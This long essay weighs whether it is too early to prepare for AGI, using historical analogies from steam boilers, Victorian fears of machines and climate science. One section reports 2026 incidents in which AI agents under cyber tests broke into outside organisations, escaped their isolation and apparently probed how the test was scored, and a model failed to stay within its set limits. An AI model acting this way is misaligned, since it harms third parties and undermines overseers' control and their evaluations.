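Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, prefers a comparison with jet engines. He seems to have first made it in an online conversation with Ng, which the organisers' notice, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023), dates to 7 April 2023. They were responding to an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. According to the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun asked how anyone could design seatbelts before there were cars, or safe jet engines before the aeroplane. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that LeCun told a Paris press event in June that people's questions about AI were like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. PYMNTS's *Meta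 Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reports that he used aviation again in October to argue against regulating AI research.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity* (2016), the historian Michael Bess recalls an unnamed scientist telling him that worrying about the Singularity, a predicted turning point at which machines far outstrip human minds, was like warning a cave man about global warming as he lit his fire. Bess replied that people should also look at how far and how fast technology had come. He pointed out that science, engineering and technology employed 0.03% of American workers in 1850, 1.1% in 1950 and 4.2% in 2001. These figures show how much the effort put into invention has grown, but not how much more AGI would need.

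### Distance and wasted work

All three comparisons combine two claims, that the danger is far off and that working on it now would be wasted effort. Ng combined them in 2015 when he called evil AI "just so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that."

But there can be plenty to do about a distant danger. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if telescopes showed an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. A danger can also be too close for anyone to do anything about it, such as a large asteroid discovered the day before it hits.

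Work on overpopulation on Mars would be wasted now mainly because crowding would build up slowly, in view of settlers who knew far more about it than we do, rather than because it is far off. A colony of 1,000 people that doubled every 25 years would need about 500 years to pass a billion. A reader in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum thread about "unfriendly" AI, made the related point that the Martian problem can't begin until several other things have happened. We may have much less warning with AI. METR's rough estimate of the leading models' time horizon more than doubled between January and March 2026.

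A single cave man who gave up fire to prevent climate change would have been cold and changed nothing. But there was a long period before the present when a warning could have been useful, and in the 1890s scientists were already estimating how burning coal would affect the climate. Comparing AI to the cave man's campfire assumes that it is still too early for a warning to be useful, which is the point in dispute.

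LeCun's argument depends least on human-level AI being far off. He told the Paris audience there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, and in April he had expected this within a few decades. He argues that nobody can make a machine safe without a design for it, so the discussion is premature until someone has a "blueprint" with at least a chance of reaching human intelligence. The year 1930 does not fit his argument well, because a blueprint for the turbojet already existed. The British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on one that January, seven years before he got one to run.

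Still, LeCun is right that much of jet safety had to wait for jets. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators traced the fault to metal fatigue by filling and emptying a pressurised cabin in a water tank until it split, a test nobody could have run in 1930. But engineers had been studying metal fatigue since railway axles began to snap in the 1840s, so some of the knowledge the investigators needed predated the aeroplane. LeCun has said that the decades of fine tuning that made airliners safe took real expertise. TIME's *Yann LeCun* includes an editors' note to that remark about the harm done by the trial and error.

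Ng has since changed part of his position. In the 2023 conversation he thought "some sort of AGI" might come after another 30 or 50 years of progress. He also called for more research on AI safety, so he no longer believed that nothing useful could be done. He still firmly opposed a pause and thought it implausible that an AI would escape and overpower humanity in the coming decades, or perhaps centuries.

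### A model of when to start

Suppose a group can pay for one programme of safety research and has to choose between running it now and running it in ten years. The choice depends on five quantities:

- *P*, the probability that the technology arrives within fifty years
- *p*, the part of *P* that falls in the first ten years
- *H*, the harm it does if nobody has prepared
- *r*, the share of that harm that well-informed work would prevent
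- *L*, the share of this benefit that is lost if people do the work before they understand the technology

Work done now helps whenever the technology arrives, but it is less useful because it is partly guesswork. Waiting ten years would remove the guesswork, but the work would be useless if the technology had already arrived.

value of starting now = *P* × *H* × *r* × (1 − *L*)

value of waiting = (*P* − *p*) × *H* × *r*

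Both sets of figures below are made up for illustration. The units of harm are arbitrary.

| | Distant and poorly understood | Closer and better understood |
|---|---|---|
| *P*, arrival within fifty years | 20% | 60% |
| *p*, arrival within ten years | 1% | 30% |
| *H*, harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| *r*, share prevented | 10% | 10% |
| *L*, share lost by being early | 70% | 40% |
| **Value of starting now** | **6** | **36** |
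| **Value of waiting** | **19** | **30** |

The group should wait in the left-hand case and start now in the right-hand one. Rearranging the two formulas shows that it should start now if *p* ÷ *P*, the share of the risk that falls within the ten-year wait, is greater than *L*, the loss from being early. That share is 5% on the left, where the loss is 70%, and 50% on the right, where the loss is 40%.

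Changing only *L* can reverse either answer. If early work on the distant technology lost 3% of its value, starting now would be worth 19.4, slightly more than waiting. If early work on the closer technology lost 60%, starting now would be worth 24 and waiting would be better, even with a 30% chance that the technology arrived before anyone had done anything. So whether to start now depends on *L* as well as on how near AGI is.

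The size of the harm, *H*, drops out of the rule for when to do the work. In this model it affects only whether the work is worth funding at all, although people who want early work on AI often stress how terrible the outcome could be. The model is too strict here, because a group that faces a large enough harm would fund some work now and more later. It also ignores that early researchers train later ones and find out which approaches fail.

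### Rutherford's "moonshine"

A common reply to the "too early" argument is that experts are bad at judging *p*. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of getting power from the transmutation of atoms as "moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. Russell (2014) tells this story in *Of myths and moonshine* in answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that intelligent machines were centuries away. Russell argues that experts may confidently rule something out only hours before someone thinks of a way to do it.

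People retell the story of Rutherford and Szilard because the timing was so extraordinary. But many AI forecasts have made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon, including Marvin Minsky's in 1970. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 MetaFilter thread, one reader complained that AI had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive. Also, only Szilard's idea came within hours of Rutherford's remark. He demonstrated the reaction he needed, in uranium, in March 1939, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945.

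What Szilard did in those years is more instructive than his moment at the kerb. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He then looked for an element that would sustain the reaction, but he tried the wrong ones and the search produced very little. In December 1938 he told the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the evidence that uranium splits. Szilard's head start helped him to see at once what fission meant, and by the following summer he was helping to warn President Roosevelt. So Rutherford's estimate of *p* was much too low, but *L* really was high until somebody discovered fission.

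Russell has a better answer on *L*. Nuclear fusion researchers treat containing the reaction as part of designing a reactor, and he wants AI researchers to treat alignment with human values the same way. Even fairly unintelligent systems will have to respect those values if they work among people, so researchers can practise on them long before AGI. If he is right, early work is more like studying railway axles than guessing at the safety of an unknown engine.

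### Waiting for a signal

The model assumes that people who decide to wait ten years will start after ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts they would. In an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he argues that people who call AGI too far off to work on are really proposing to wait for some unspecified signal for everybody to begin, and that no such signal is coming.

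Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 paper by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three, five never reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people failed to respond because they were afraid of looking foolish, not because they lacked evidence. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

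Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that there will be warning signs before AGI arrives, but no clear signal that it is time to act. He adds that important inventions have often seemed decades away just five years before they appeared, even to scientists in the field.

Some people do think there will be a signal. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni has proposed watching for "canaries", advances that would give warning in time, as the birds once did in coal mines. A reply in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this works only if there is enough time between such an advance and AGI. LeCun also named some signals in 2023, saying that if AI were anywhere near human level, we would have cars that drive themselves everywhere and robots that can clear a dinner table.

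The record so far favours Yudkowsky. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people once expected to mark the approach of AGI, such as winning at chess and Go or passing a Turing test, and notes that AI reached them without producing agreement that AGI was imminent. It gives a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind performed at that level in July 2025, but people continued to disagree about AGI much as before.

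A missing signal can change the advice in the left-hand column of the table. Suppose that the group, without a signal to prompt it, starts after thirty years instead of ten, and that 15 of the 20 percentage points of risk fall within that time. Waiting is then worth only 5, and starting now is slightly better at 6. But Yudkowsky's argument alone would also have justified starting work on AGI in 1900, when there was no alarm either, and hardly anyone would say that people should have begun then. Someone who accepts the argument still has to estimate *p* and *L*.

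### Could anyone have steered it?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance at Oxford, questions *r*. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) accepts that AI may matter as much as the industrial revolution. But it is not clear that an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to turn out well could have done much that would still make a foreseeable difference today. The same goes for people around at the beginning of electricity, steel or the wheel. A technology can be enormously important without giving anyone leverage, by which he means the ability to push a lasting outcome one way or the other.

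This objection differs from the futility reading of the biology comparison, in which the obstacle is missing science. Garfinkel's Englishman might have understood steam perfectly and still had no way to influence what millions of buyers, workers and inventors did with it. If *r* is close to zero, waiting to act has as little value as starting now, so the objection isn't really about being early.

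This argument depends on a high standard, since Garfinkel is asking about effects that last for centuries. A person who wanted fewer deaths from boiler explosions within their own lifetime had a much easier task. People may also have more influence over some AI risks than they had over industry as a whole. An accident bad enough to derail civilisation may or may not happen, and its effects would last. Garfinkel discusses that possibility, although he found the published arguments for it thin and hard to connect with real machine learning. He still supported work on AI safety and governance, because he saw plausible ways to help and thought that probably fewer than a hundred people in the world were trying.

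Two years later Garfinkel made a prediction that anyone can now check. He said in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) that if AI improves gradually, fundamental safety problems should show up in small failures before they show up in extreme ones, so people would be less likely to be caught off guard. He didn't promise that they would respond well, and gave climate change as an example of a problem that people saw coming and still haven't dealt with properly.

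### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in August. METR's investigation, published the same month, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's interpretation was that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

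Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company halted training aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced that it was also pausing other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

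It is no longer too early to worry about agents like these. They have already done damage outside the laboratory, and their developers can study what went wrong and build better controls. The failures were also limited and recoverable, much as Garfinkel had expected they would be if progress was gradual.

LeCun's 2023 position has held up less well. He wanted governments to regulate products but not research and development. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, he said that if a small-scale trial caused real harm, the developer should not deploy that product, and that nobody should ban research because of it. But the harm in 2026 came from testing and training, so rules that applied only to finished products would have taken effect too late to prevent it.

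The break-ins are poor evidence that AGI is near, however, because an agent can break into a computer network without being able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. LeCun could fairly say that his blueprint is still missing. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* records that when an OpenAI researcher left in May 2024 with a warning about controlling machines much smarter than people, LeCun answered that the field first needed a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an interview from a year later in which he said that making language models bigger was "just not going to" produce human-level AI. If AGI grows out of today's agents, *L* for AGI has already fallen a long way, but if it needs a quite different design, *L* would remain high and much of the work on controlling these agents could be wasted.

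There is a little evidence on how well such work carries over from one model to the next. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. The company had tightened its controls only weeks earlier. The tests carried over well enough to catch the problem, but OpenAI's measures for keeping the earlier model within bounds were apparently not enough for the next one.

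## What did people in the industrial age foresee, and did it help?

Between 1844 and 1879, several well-known writers described machines that live and breed, although the comparison between AGI and superhuman biology suggests that nobody sensible in the age of steam would have worried about them. One of these writers called on people to destroy every machine in existence. Others in the same century warned of exploding boilers, lost jobs and a changing climate. The outcomes of these warnings are better evidence than guesses about what someone in 1800 might have thought.

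### The first worries about living machines

The oldest of these fears was about superhuman biology and had nothing to do with steam engines. In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein makes a creature stronger and faster than any man, then starts making it a mate. He stops when he imagines the two having children, "a race of devils" that would endanger the human species. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, who study artificial life, mention the passage in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their 2020 book on the history of self-reproducing machines.

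Benjamin Disraeli, a future British prime minister, came closer to the modern worry. According to The Victorian Web, he visited Manchester in 1843 and was fascinated by its industry. In his novel *Coningsby*, published the next year, the narrator asks why anyone should deny that a machine lives, since it breathes, moves and has a voice. He says the "mystery of mysteries" is "to view machines making machines". Manchester engineers were already selling lathes and planing machines that cut parts for other machines. Disraeli called the sight a cause for "awful" speculation but did not say what he thought would come of it.

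Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) gave people a new way to speculate about technology. Reviewing it in 1860, the American botanist Asa Gray compared natural selection with the way people improve their boats, and remarked that if boats could breed, the improvements would spread as they do among cattle. Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, went further in June 1863. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a pseudonymous letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, he argued that people were building their own successors as rulers of the earth.

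Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), find that discussion of machines that both reproduce and evolve began in the 1860s, within a decade of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Steam engines had been at work for 150 years by then, but their superiority to horses had not been enough to start that discussion. People also needed a theory of how complicated things could develop without anyone planning them. The biology comparison, in which an observer in 1800 extrapolates from engines alone, leaves out the need for such a theory.

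### Butler's argument, step by step

Butler rewrote the letter several times, and it reached its fullest form in three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator visits a country that has destroyed most of its machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. Taken together, the letter and the treatise make this argument:

1. Machines have improved enormously in a thousand years, while animals and plants have changed slowly.
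2. Conscious life grew out of matter that had no consciousness, so machines could become conscious too.
3. Machines already reproduce, because machines make most other machines. They need people's help, but clover needs the help of bees, and nobody denies that clover reproduces.
4. People keep the designs that serve them best and drop the others, which does for machines what natural selection does for animals.
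5. People profit from better machines, so the improvements will keep accumulating.
6. People depend on machines so heavily that they could not suddenly give up steam without a general breakdown.
7. Machines will therefore rule in the end, unless people stop their development while they still can.

Butler anticipated the objection that machines are too narrow. In *The Machines*, the last of the three chapters, the treatise's writer admits that a machine has "superhuman" strength and accuracy only within a narrow range of action. He says "it shows badly in a dilemma" and can go from bad to worse when something disturbs it. This could also describe some AI systems in 2026. The writer blames the weakness on the machines' youth. He points to devices that already help a steam engine cope, such as the governor, which regulates its power, and asks readers to imagine a hundred thousand years of such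 improvements.

This is a weak part of the argument. A governor copes with one disturbance that its designer foresaw, and an engine with a hundred such devices would cope with a hundred foreseen disturbances. Butler's treatise-writer replies that an oyster can deal only with the emergencies likely to happen to it, and that the same is true of people. But people manage many emergencies that none of their ancestors met, and adding more governors would not have given engines that ability.

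The fourth step stretches Darwin's theory. *Machine Evolution*, a forum post, points out that designers introduce changes on purpose and can compare many designs before building any. They also store the plans outside the machine, so an abandoned idea can come back, whereas a gene that dies out is lost unless the same mutation happens again. These differences let machines change much faster than animals, which helps Butler's case. But they also mean machines have the features designers and buyers want, rather than those that help a machine survive on its own. The analogy with natural selection therefore gives little reason to expect machines to acquire aims that conflict with ours.

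In *The Book of the Machines*, the first of the three chapters, Butler's treatise-writer says he fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are changing. He reports that complacent people tell him the revolution will not come for ten thousand years, or ten times that, and ask, "Is it wise to be uneasy about a contingency which is so remote?" Andrew Ng made much the same point with his remark about overpopulation on Mars. The treatise-writer says only that he would be horrified to think of any other kind of being surpassing his descendants. He does not dispute the date or explain why anyone should act so early.

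His remedy is to destroy every improvement of the previous three hundred years. The novel's only serious reply comes from an author who regards machines as extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, machines can't supplant people because they are parts of people. Butler had argued a version of this in 1865, two years after his letter about machines as successors.

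### Did anyone believe it?

The most famous Victorian forecast of machine rule, in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, was by his own account a parody of arguments from analogy. In a letter to Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*), Butler called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd". He said he had first developed it "for mere fun" and put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), Bishop Joseph Butler's defence of Christianity. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

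Butler had a motive for saying so, since he admired Darwin and feared that reviewers had made him seem to be laughing at Darwin's theory. He also kept returning to the idea for nine years, which suggests it was more than a joke. Taylor and Dorin think he was working through the theory's implications for machines and people. Both could be true, but his letter makes it hard to present him as seriously alarmed.

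The narrator of George Eliot's *Shadows Of The Coming Race (1879)*, a chapter of her last book, has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones, and wonders whether such devices will eventually put the whole human race out of work. The machines might become able to feed and repair themselves, then reproduce by splitting or budding, after which natural selection would drive humans extinct. They would have no consciousness, so the planet could be full of intricate activity that nobody experiences.

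The narrator's friend Trost argues mainly that machines need human skill to build and feed them, but also that they will create work. He says each delicate instrument opens up discoveries that would occupy stronger minds than the narrator's for generations. When Trost angrily asks whose premises the narrator is using, the narrator replies that such ideas are floating about in the air and "Nobody really holds them."

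Alfred Marshall, later one of Britain's most influential economists, seems to have been in earnest but not worried. In about 1867 he read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a discussion club at Cambridge, in which he imagined a machine containing many wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine would join them with a light band, and each repetition would tighten the band until one wheel's movement reliably set off the other. The machine would thus learn which events go together, and it could also learn from good and bad results. Marshall thought a very powerful one might discover laws of nature unknown to people. His club had distinguished members, but nobody published the paper until 1994.

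This record is a problem for the biology comparison, which assumes that people in the steam age made a mistake, or were at least in danger of making one. Butler and Eliot both disowned the idea, and when Butler's characters give dates, they talk of ten thousand years or more. None of these writers seriously feared that living machines would arrive soon. Anyone who uses the comparison to warn against a real historical error still has to show that someone made it.

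### What came true

| What they foresaw | Who foresaw it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People could not give up machines without a collapse | Butler, 1872 | Arguably true of Britain already; now true of most of the world |
| Machines that learn from experience | Marshall, about 1867 | Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple learning machine, in 1958 |
| Machines that hear and speak | Butler, 1872 | A Bell Laboratories machine recognised spoken digits in 1952; fluent conversation came in the 2020s |
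| Machines that feed, repair and reproduce themselves | Eliot, 1879 | Computer programs have copied themselves since the 1970s, but no large machine does all three |
| Human bodies waste away from disuse | Butler, 1872; Eliot, 1879 | People in industrial countries grew taller and live far longer |
| Machines rule or replace humanity | Butler, 1863; Eliot, 1879 | Has not happened |

Taylor and Dorin concluded in 2018 that nobody had yet built the large self-reproducing machines these writers imagined. They counted computer viruses and manufactured bacteria among the nearest equivalents, and said both deserve careful thought.

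The Victorians would have been surprised that machines could hold a conversation and prove theorems before any could find their own fuel. A reader commenting on the reprint of Eliot's chapter thinks it odd that she pictured machines budding one by one, when factories full of machinery were already making machines. Butler had considered the factory version and compared a complicated machine to a city. The reader suggests that machine-run factories should have been much easier to predict than reasoning machines. That may be true, but they have been harder to complete, because people still run the mines, power stations and supply chains that such factories need.

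None of this foresight seems to have helped anybody prepare. Alan Turing mentioned Butler in a talk in 1951, so the idea survived, but by then engineers had computers to think about and did not need a novel to suggest the possibility. Under the earlier model of when to start preparing, work done in 1872 would have lost nearly all its value because it came too early.

### High-pressure steam

James Watt knew that high-pressure steam could drive a piston by its own pressure, but he objected to it because he expected boilers to burst. His own engines used steam at only slightly above atmospheric pressure and got most of their force from the vacuum left when the steam condensed. He also had a commercial reason to object, since a high-pressure engine could work without the condenser that his patent protected. Richard Trevithick, who built high-pressure engines anyway, recalled near the end of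 his life that Watt had said Trevithick deserved hanging for it.

In September 1803 one of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed four men. The boy in charge had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer had stopped the engine without letting the steam escape. Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were exaggerating the accident. He also added a second safety valve that the operator could not reach, and a lead plug that would melt and release the steam if the water ran too low. Watt had been right about the danger of high-pressure steam, but Trevithick's changes were more useful than Watt's advice to avoid it altogether, because locomotives depended on it.

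The worst losses came on American rivers, where steamboats used high-pressure engines from 1816. In 1830 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, a society for promoting the mechanical arts, began to investigate the explosions. The Treasury paid for apparatus, probably with the federal government's first grant for technical research. Engineers had several theories about the cause, including one that overheated boilers turned water into explosive hydrogen. The institute's committee watched water boil through glass windows in a small test boiler and deliberately burst others. It rejected the hydrogen theory and found that an ordinary, gradual rise in pressure could cause a violent explosion. Its reports of 1836 and 1837 also covered the strength of boiler iron, and the committee drafted a law for Congress.

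Congress passed a weaker law in 1838, a few months after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required inspections but set no criteria for them. Explosions continued, and in 1848 the commissioner of patents estimated that 233 of them had killed 2,562 people since 1816. A much stronger law in 1852 capped the working pressure of boilers on passenger steamers, made inspectors test the boilers with water at one and a half times that pressure, and required engineers to hold a licence. Deaths from explosions fell, although a boiler explosion on the *Sultana* in 1865 led to the deaths of more than a thousand people.

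Effective regulation came almost half a century after the Greenwich explosion and about sixteen years after the committee's first report. That was slow, given that the danger had killed people in public and engineers knew how to reduce it.

### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of his day, had long believed that machinery benefited everyone once workers had moved to new jobs. In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and said he had been mistaken. He wrote that the workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error."

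He supported this with a hypothetical calculation rather than statistics. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. In a normal year, his workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000. He lives on the £2,000 profit and has £13,000 to pay wages again. One year, half the workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce necessaries worth £7,500. After he takes his £2,000, only £5,500 is left for the next year's wages. He is no poorer, but he has £7,500 less to spend on wages, and the work that money paid for is gone.

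Ricardo showed that this could happen, but not how often. In his example, the machine arrives suddenly and the money for it comes out of the wage fund. In practice, he thought, employers introduced machines gradually and mostly paid for them with new savings. Cheaper goods could also help capitalists save more and hire people back.

As a member of the House of Commons, Ricardo was better placed than most forecasters to act on what he foresaw. He advised against restricting machinery, arguing that capital would then move abroad and leave British workers even worse off. Parliament did little for the workers who lost out. In the 1830s the Commons rejected bills to set minimum wages for hand-loom weavers, whose trade was collapsing, and in 1841 a royal commission advised against intervening. Economists still debate Ricardo's chapter, but its influence came too late to help the weavers.

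### Arrhenius and the coal

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 to 6 °C. Earlier in the century the physicist John Tyndall had measured how the gas absorbs heat radiation. Arrhenius combined this work with an American astronomer's measurements of radiation from the Moon, and calculated the effect by hand for each band of latitude. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, gave a best estimate of 3 °C. Arrhenius's figure was too high, but respectable for a calculation made before there were computers or a proper theory of the atmosphere.

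Arrhenius was mainly trying to explain the ice ages. His colleague Arvid Högbom had estimated how much carbon dioxide the world's coal fires produced, and at the 1890s rate, burning coal would have taken thousands of years to change the climate much. Arrhenius expected future generations to enjoy the warmth. He was right about the mechanism but underestimated the speed, because he did not foresee how much coal, oil and gas people would burn. By the early 2020s, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air was about 50% above its pre-industrial level.

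Other scientists soon lost interest. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström published measurements that seemed to show that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed almost all the radiation it could, so adding more would make little difference. Researchers did not fully correct that mistake until the 1950s. Charles Keeling began measuring the gas continuously on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. Governments signed their first climate treaty in 1992, 96 years after Arrhenius's paper, and emissions have risen a good deal since then.

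### What made a warning useful

A known mechanism was necessary in these cases, but not enough. Arrhenius had the best physics of the three, but his forecast drew the slowest response. The harm from boilers, unlike harm from a changing climate, was sudden, easy to count and plainly due to the boiler. Congress was also an obvious regulator, since it could make rules for boats that carried passengers between states. Nobody had comparable authority over the world's coal fires, and Arrhenius expected the warming they caused to be pleasant.

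Ricardo's warning described a mechanism and a harm that officials could have measured in wages, and Parliament had the power to respond. The warning failed because those in power, Ricardo included, thought that intervention would do more damage than the machines. So a warning's success depends partly on what people would have to do about it. Watt wanted engineers to avoid high pressure, and Butler's imaginary author wanted to destroy three centuries of machinery. Neither proposal had much chance of being adopted. The steamboat law let owners keep their high-pressure engines if they used better iron and submitted to an annual test.

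Three episodes are too few to establish a rule, and a different three might lead to another conclusion. They do suggest sorting worries about AI by what is known about each. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents resemble the boiler explosions, because investigators could count the agents and the developers could change their tests within weeks. A takeover by AGI is harder to place because researchers have no record of harm to measure and disagree about how the systems would behave, though they know much more about its possible mechanism than Butler knew about machine evolution. Governments would also have far fewer people to persuade than they do over coal, since only a few companies can build the most advanced models.

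### The prophets people remember

All these warnings are famous partly because they turned out to be right, or at least interesting. Suppose that people made 1,000 bold predictions about machines in the nineteenth century and that 20 came true. If later writers quote 15 of those 20 but only 10 of the 980 failures, then 60% of the predictions a modern reader sees will be correct, compared with 2% of all those made. These figures are invented, but selective quotation does make the past look far more foreseeable than it was.

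Taylor and Dorin's *Afterword (2024)* adds a less familiar figure, John Adolphus Etzler, to their history as an early writer on self-reproducing machines, active from the 1820s to the 1840s. In 1833 Etzler promised that machines driven by wind, waves and sunlight could create a paradise without labour within ten years. His followers founded a colony in Venezuela in the 1840s, where many of them died and the scheme collapsed. Anyone who cites Butler as proof that Victorians could foresee the future of machines should also count Etzler's failed prediction.

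Stories about foolish worriers need the same caution. In one popular tale, the science writer Dionysius Lardner warned that passengers on fast trains would be unable to breathe, but nobody has found the remark in his works. In another, a Bavarian medical board declared in the 1830s that the speed of trains would damage travellers' brains, but historians have looked for the report and found no trace of it. Both tales may have lasted because they are convenient for people who want to mock present-day fears.

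One documented prediction was partly right. In March 1825 the *Quarterly Review*, a leading British magazine, ridiculed the idea of locomotives going twice as fast as stagecoaches and hoped that Parliament would limit them to eight or nine miles an hour. Four years later George and Robert Stephenson's *Rocket* reached almost thirty. But the same article supported building the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. It was also right that speed would be dangerous. On the line's opening day in 1830, the *Rocket* ran over and fatally injured William Huskisson, a Member of Parliament who had stepped down onto the track.

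## Do birds and brains show how hard it is to build a machine that matches them?

Some forecasters compare a future machine with a living thing that has the same ability, instead of with an earlier machine. In the nineteenth century, birds showed that something heavier than air could fly. Human brains show that an object weighing about 1.4 kilograms can do mathematics and run a company. A forecaster can measure how much power a bird has or how much computation a brain does, then work out when machines will have as much. But people also cite birds and brains to argue that machines are a long way off, because living things are so intricate and efficient.

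### Birds and engines

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that the complexity of the brain is almost no evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. He imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s who hears that winged machines will fly once engines are strong and light enough. The sceptic replies that birds flap while the machines have propellers, that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. These points were reasonable, but the Wright brothers still flew in December 1903. Modern sceptics of AI similarly point out that brains learn from less data than artificial neural networks, can reorganise themselves after damage, and probably don't learn by backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network after each mistake.

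Kokotajlo argues that evolution tends to produce intricate, efficient designs even where a crude one would work. A brain ten times larger would use far more energy and make birth harder, so evolution favoured clever shortcuts over size. A childhood ten times longer would allow more learning but also raise the risk of being eaten, so animals have instincts. An engineer with a data centre faces neither limit. If a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain were enough for human-level AI, the human brain would still look exactly as it does. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1, so learning how intricate the brain is should barely change a forecaster's odds.

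Sceptics therefore have to show that the brain has a feature that AI can't do without and that engineers won't find soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo's best candidate is learning from few examples. A manager may find out only after several years whether a strategy worked, so an AI that needs millions of examples would struggle to learn the job. Researchers had also spent decades trying to make machines learn from fewer examples. In 2021 Kokotajlo called this a good argument but wasn't convinced by it. It still has some force in 2026, because AI systems do best at work that a computer can check, where they can get almost unlimited practice.

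According to Kokotajlo, the arrival of flight depended mainly on how much power engines produced for their weight. Stephenson's *Rocket* of 1829 produced about 15 kilowatts and weighed 4.3 tonnes, or 3.5 watts per kilogram. The Wrights' petrol engine produced about 9 kilowatts and weighed about 82 kilograms, or 110 watts per kilogram. Kokotajlo plotted the power-to-weight ratios of engines from across the period and found that they matched bird muscle at about the time of the first flight.

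His data are rough. Most of the steam figures are for whole locomotives, and he guesses that the engine made up half the weight, which would raise the *Rocket*'s figure to 7 watts per kilogram. The figure for birds comes from one species, and his research assistant couldn't find the power or weight of many engines. But engines improved so much between 1829 and 1903 that errors of a factor of two hardly matter.

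### Was engine power picked in hindsight?

Kokotajlo knew when aeroplanes had arrived, so he could have chosen whichever trend fit 1903. He says he chose engine power by intuition before he had any data. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wrights' engine and found it was close to bird muscle, and he had the other engines researched only after that. So he didn't search through dozens of trends for a good match. However, a century of aviation history informed his intuition.

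A better answer to the charge of hindsight is that the English engineer George Cayley identified the right variable 94 years before the first powered airplane flight. He wrote in 1809 that powered flight required an engine with more power for its weight than animal muscle. But he also expected flight soon, because he had no way of knowing how slowly engines would improve.

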